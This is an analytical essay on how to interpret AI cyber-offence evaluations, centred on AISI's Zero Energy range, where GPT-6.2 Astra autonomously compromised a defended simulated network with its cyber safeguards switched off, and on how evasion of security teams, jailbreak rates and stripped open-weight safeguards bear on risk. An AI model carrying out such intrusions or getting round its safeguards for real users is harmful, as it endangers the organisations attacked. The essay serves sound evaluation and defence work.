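Few evaluators have tested agents both with and without defences, so readers usually have to interpret results from ranges that lacked at least one defence. Suppose an agent copies the engineering firm's product designs in 9 of 10 runs with MFA off, and nobody has tested it with MFA on. The directors will still want to know what the result means for their firm.

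### What successes and failures imply

An agent's success when a defence is missing doesn't show that it would succeed with the defence in place. The agent may have depended on a stolen password in all nine runs, in which case MFA would have stopped it, or it may have had other ways in that it didn't need.

When defences were missing, an agent's failure is usually more informative than its success. If MFA only closes off routes, every attack that works with MFA on would also work with it off. The agent's chance of success with MFA off is then an upper limit on its chance with MFA on, so an agent that can't reach the designs with MFA off will probably not reach them with it on.

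The logs can sometimes provide a lower limit too. Suppose the agent used a stolen password in six of the nine successful runs, and in the other three exploited a flaw in the customer portal that needs no login. MFA would not have stopped those three. If the agent worked the same way with MFA on, it should succeed in roughly 3 to 9 of 10 runs. That range is wide, but finding it requires no extra runs. This reasoning doesn't work when the missing defence is an active defender, who might notice an attack on any route.

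The upper limit holds only if defences close routes without opening new ones, but some defences do both. An identity provider or a firewall has flaws of its own, and an agent may be able to take it over, as attackers did with the endpoint management tool in *Synthetic APTs*. Single sign-on can also help an attacker, because one stolen account may open every application.

An agent's failure without defences is evidence that it would fail with them only if the agent, tools and budget stay the same. An agent that fails with 10 million tokens and no defences may succeed with 100 million tokens and the defences on. A failure also doesn't count if the agent refused to try or the target crashed, and a few failures may just be bad luck.

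Finally, a failure shows only that the agent did not break into the network tested. It may still be able to break into a company with weaker defences.

### Overstatement or fair warning

Some readers conclude that results obtained without defences overstate the threat, and they have a good case. Attacks need many steps, and each added defence can interrupt one. If five extra controls each independently stopped half of all attempts, an agent that always succeeded without them would succeed about 3% of the time with them. The true figure could be much higher, because real controls overlap and agents can try again, but modest obstacles can still have a large combined effect. A real attacker can also lose access after one mistake, while an agent on an unmonitored range can make hundreds and keep its access.

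Some evidence suggests that undefended tests miss something important. Irregular compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on narrow tasks in three areas. The newer model scored 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for the older one, but in evasion the two models scored 52% and 51%. If evasion has hardly improved, a sharp rise in scores on unmonitored ranges may exaggerate how much more dangerous the new model is to a company that watches its network.

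Others see undefended results as a fair warning, because many organisations are weakly defended. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* covers the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames years of neglected technology and a failure to put even basic protections in place. The NCSC's Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed.

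Attackers can also choose their targets. If an attacker sends an agent against 1,000 companies at $200 each, and only 2% of them are as weak as the range, the attacker spends $200,000 and compromises 20 companies, at $10,000 each. This harm occurs even though the average company on the list is in far less danger than the range result suggests.

According to the NCSC's report, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote services. This suggests that attackers can still exploit familiar weaknesses, but the figure counts incidents, so it doesn't show how many organisations have those weaknesses. All four are ways of getting in, the stage that an assumed-breach test leaves out.

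The two positions support different claims:

| Claim | Does success on an undefended range support it? | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can carry out a long attack without help | Yes | Logs that rule out accidental shortcuts |
| The new model is a better attacker than the old one | Yes, on similar networks | The same tools and budget for both |
| Some organisations are at risk | Yes, if they resemble the range | Evidence of how many do |
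| A typical company is at risk | Only weakly | A range configured like a typical company |
| A well-defended company is at risk | No | A defended arm with active defenders |

A company that knows its own network can give less weight to a result from an undefended range for each working control that its network has and the range lacked. A government can't make this adjustment because it is responsible for thousands of networks it has never inspected, so it is right to treat such results as a warning.

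### What happened in Zero Energy

Zero Energy is the best-known test of AI agents against a network that its builders tried to defend properly. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC reviewed its security design.

The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore* explains that the range's three Active Directory forests are separate, so an attacker who controls the office computers doesn't automatically control the research systems. The company uses single sign-on, and its administrators have a dedicated workstation. The machines sign or encrypt internal traffic, and endpoint protection can block malicious software.

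AISI planted no path to the objective, and the experts who reviewed the network had found no complete one. The agent started on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no login credentials, and the range had no internet connection. Help Net Security reports that AISI told the agent only its objective. The agent had to recover the stored password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the main administrator account in the research domain, which would give it administrative control of that domain's Windows systems.

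| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful runs | No successful runs |

Mathur reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Leaving that run out is reasonable, and counting it as a failure would still give 11 successes in 12 runs.

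Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence that the model can reliably compromise this network, with a true success rate of at least 78% (one-sided 95% confidence bound). Because every run used the same network design, the result is only weak evidence about how many other networks the model could compromise. One run on each of 12 different networks would be much more informative about companies in general.

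GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while TecnoAndroid reports that the longest took nearly 59 hours. The cost estimates use OpenAI's prices from 17 November and exclude the computers that hosted the range and the system that monitored the agents.

The outcome surprised AISI. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The agents formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, such as The Last Ones. This behaviour is probably the most important finding, because a network without a planted path has no clues from its builders for an agent to follow.

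### What Zero Energy left out

AISI was open about the test's limits. Some made the agents' task easier and others made it harder.

| Condition | Likely effect on the agent's task | What the result can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Router fault exposed internal services | Easier | Whether the agent could get in from outside |
| No active defenders | Easier | Whether it could avoid or outrun a security team |
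| Credential Guard and related protections off | Easier | How it would do against Windows machines that have them |
| Patches from before September 2026 | Easier, if it used a flaw that later patches fix | How it would do against a company that patches within hours |
| Model safeguards off | Easier | What an ordinary user could do with the public model |
| Small network | Easier | How well it would find its way around a large company |
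| No cloud identity provider | Unclear | How it would do against a cloud login |
| No real users or neglected old systems | Harder | Whether it could trick staff or exploit forgotten machines |
| No internet access or human help | Harder | What a skilled attacker could do with the model |

The missing cloud identity provider is hard to classify because it would have added risk scoring and detection, but also another target. Help Net Security doesn't name MFA, a WAF or bot defence among the protections, though it says its list is incomplete. Even if the range had a WAF and bot defence, the router fault may have let the agents avoid them.

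The fault is realistic, since real companies misconfigure routers too. But Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI's review of the range had not detected it. The absence of a known path is less impressive because the experts had missed at least one serious weakness.

The label "hardened" is too vague, as the state of the patches shows. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, the patches were more than two months old. Patches that old match the basic level in the fictional engineering firm's profile, while Zero Energy's administrator workstation and protected internal traffic match the hardened level. Mathur's article describes Zero Energy as both "weakly defended" and "hardened", apparently because it applies AISI's description of The Last Ones to the newer range.

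The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable about the models' skill, since better agent software, a larger budget or a human partner could all improve the results. But the findings don't show that real companies would do at least as badly as the simulated one. A security team, current patches or Credential Guard would probably lower the agents' success rate, so the result is closer to a ceiling for a company that has all three.

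Model safeguards matter too. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can rephrase a refused request, so the remaining 8.5% is not negligible. But a 15-hour attack requires the model to keep complying with requests, and OpenAI also monitors accounts. The figures concern single requests in OpenAI's own tests, so they can't be used to estimate how often the public model would complete Zero Energy.

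### How the NCSC read the result

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by its deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh, argues that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine quotes Haigh as saying that the test results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, and that they aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

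He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. This is consistent with his caution. Zero Energy shows what the models can do to one network, but the warning about UK companies also relies on what the NCSC knows from its own work about common security practices in the UK. The claim is still modest, because "some share" could mean 1% of networks or 40%.

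According to Diario TI, Haigh believes defenders could detect such attacks, but that detection helps only if they react in time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, a security team would have about 15 hours to respond. In the fastest run, an attack that began at midnight would have ended before most offices opened, so an alert that nobody read until morning would have been useless even if the detection tool had worked perfectly.

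Haigh expects models with publicly available weights to reach a similar level during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they are four to six months behind the best models. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so the same estimate would put an open-weight equivalent between mid-March and mid-May. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can try to remove its safeguards, and no AI company can monitor or ban them. The fact that AISI tested with safeguards off is therefore less reassuring than it may seem.

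Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. That advice is sound even if Zero Energy overstates the danger to well-defended companies, because such an analysis could not have accounted for agents that work through a network on their own.

### Two meanings of "hardened"

Irregular's September 2026 assessment of GPT-6 Astra seems to conflict with AISI's result. Irregular concluded that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Less than three months later, AISI reported that the same model had compromised a hardened network in every completed run.

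The two organisations tested different things. Irregular's FrontierCyber gives the model a separate security objective for each product it attacks. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened", though it probably means the Elite targets, which neither model solved.

| | Zero Energy | FrontierCyber |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A simulated company network | Real software and hardware, including databases, browsers and phones |
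| What the agent needs | A chain of weaknesses anywhere in the network | A new flaw in the target, or a known flaw in a realistic configuration |
| Known missing protections | Credential Guard, recent patches | Browser sandbox, in at least one challenge |
| Meaning of "hardened" | The network follows many recommended practices | Not defined |

A company hardens a network by limiting who can log in where, separating systems and protecting powerful accounts. A browser or phone maker hardens its product by removing flaws from the code and limiting the damage any remaining flaw can do. A company can follow all the usual advice and still have one badly connected service on its network. An agent that can't break the most secure phone may still be able to take over a well-run network, because the agent has many more places to look for a weakness there.

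The difference in meaning is enough to explain the two results, but the agents' budgets and tools may also have differed, and the router fault may have helped the agents in Zero Energy. Testing the model on both kinds of target with the same tools and budget, after AISI fixes the fault, would help separate these explanations.

Irregular's report also gives a good example of how to describe success with a defence missing. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the code on web pages, and used it to run its own code. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which confines such code. Irregular disclosed this and stated that the flaw alone would not completely compromise an ordinary browser, because a full attack would also need a way out of the sandbox.

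### OpenAI's Critical threshold

The meaning of "hardened" has practical consequences because OpenAI uses the word in its safety rules. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without human help at each step:

- find and develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many hardened, real-world critical systems
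- devise and carry out new, end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It later rated both Astra models Critical. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports AISI's view that the results from Zero Energy support the rating.

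Zero Energy has little bearing on the first condition, because it is a simulation rather than a real-world critical system. Irregular's results are more relevant, because GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in products including a widely used database system and mobile devices. Whether those count as "many hardened" critical systems is debatable, especially since Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets.

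The second condition fits Zero Energy better. The agents worked without human help and used approaches that AISI had not seen before. But the attack was not clearly end-to-end, because the agents started with more access than AISI intended and stopped once they had the credential. AISI didn't test whether they could go on to steal data or damage the systems. The goal of recovering a particular administrator's password hash was also quite specific, and gave the agents more direction than a goal like "steal the company's research" would have.

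Zero Energy therefore supports OpenAI's rating but isn't enough to establish it. The range mostly qualifies as "hardened" if that means a network follows recommended practices, but it doesn't qualify if the term also requires a capable security team to be watching.

"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for taking precautions, though a company would need stronger evidence to announce that a model can break into hardened targets. In August, OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet them. Waiting for Astra to succeed against a fully defended network would have left a dangerous model with weaker protection. But a label based on "cannot rule out" doesn't prove that the model can do everything in the definition.

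OpenAI could reduce the ambiguity by publishing a minimum defence profile for a "hardened target" before testing. Otherwise, a developer that wants to avoid the rating can decide after a success that the target wasn't hardened enough.

### Recording help given to testers

Banks and their supervisors have faced a similar problem. TIBER-EU is a European Central Bank framework for testing financial firms with hired attackers, known as a red team. The red team attacks the firm's live systems without its security staff knowing in advance. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test and oversees it.

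If the testers get stuck at a stage that a real attacker with more time could eventually pass, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as an employee's account or a connection to the internal network, so that the test can continue. The red team's report records each leg-up, along with the objectives the testers reached or missed and the attack paths they tried. A supervisor can then see, for example, that the testers reached the payment system but needed a leg-up to do so.

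A leg-up also provides evidence about the defence it bypasses. If the testers spent four weeks trying to log in before the control team gave them an account, the login withstood four weeks of attempts. The router fault in Zero Energy was like an unplanned leg-up that the agents had from the first minute, so the results provide no evidence of how the external defences would have held up.

AI evaluators could adopt the practice, but they should set a fixed rule for when to help instead of relying on a control team's judgement, which might favour one model over another. At the engineering firm, for example, an agent that has no foothold after 12 hours could receive one employee's account. The evaluators would record when they gave it and report successes with and without help separately. They should treat hints the same way.

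### A reporting template

A short standard table would prevent most misunderstandings. The right-hand column applies it to GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy.

| Item | What to report | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Access, credentials, knowledge and any help during the run | Kali Linux machine with network access; no credentials or internet; knew only the objective; unintended access to internal services |
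| Objective | What counted as success | Password hash of the research domain's main administrator |
| Defences present | Each one, with a link to the defence profile | Three separate forests, single sign-on, dedicated administrator workstation, signed or encrypted traffic, endpoint protection |
| Defences absent | Those a real target would probably have | Credential Guard, recent patches, cloud identity provider |
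| Defences faulty | What failed, and in which runs | Router misconfiguration |
| Model safeguards | On, off or partly on | Cyber safeguards off |
| Active defenders | Human, AI or none | None |
| Budget | Limits, and what the runs used | Median of 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours and $168 |
| Successes | Successes out of all runs, with reasons for exclusions | 12 of 12 |
| Route taken | Which defences the agent went through, went round or never met | Router fault allowed it to reach internal services without compromising the external machines first |

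Token and time limits matter most when an agent fails, because readers need to know how much it could have used. When every run succeeds, the amount used is more informative. The last row should ideally show how many runs took each route. These counts don't need to explain the techniques, so evaluators can publish them even when the details would help attackers.

Evaluators should record a defence as "absent" only if they checked and it was not there. If they don't know whether it was running, they should write "unknown" rather than leave the entry blank, because a blank lets readers assume whatever suits them.

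The template also makes it easier to write an accurate headline. Engadget's was "OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours". Every part of it is defensible, but it gives the fastest of 12 runs as if it were typical, and "cracks" may suggest that the model broke in from outside. The article also says the model "broke in on the first try", which gives it credit for a stage that the router fault let it skip. A better version would be:

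> **Given inside access, GPT-6.2 Astra takes over a test network with no security team in 12 of 12 runs**

The first paragraph could then add that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that a typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168, and that the test didn't show whether the model could get in from the internet.

The new headline is more cautious about the conditions but no less worrying. Engadget's headline left out that the attack succeeded in all 12 runs, which rules out the luck that could explain a single five-hour success. An editor with room for only one qualification should mention the missing security team, because a team that responds in time could have stopped the attack at any stage.
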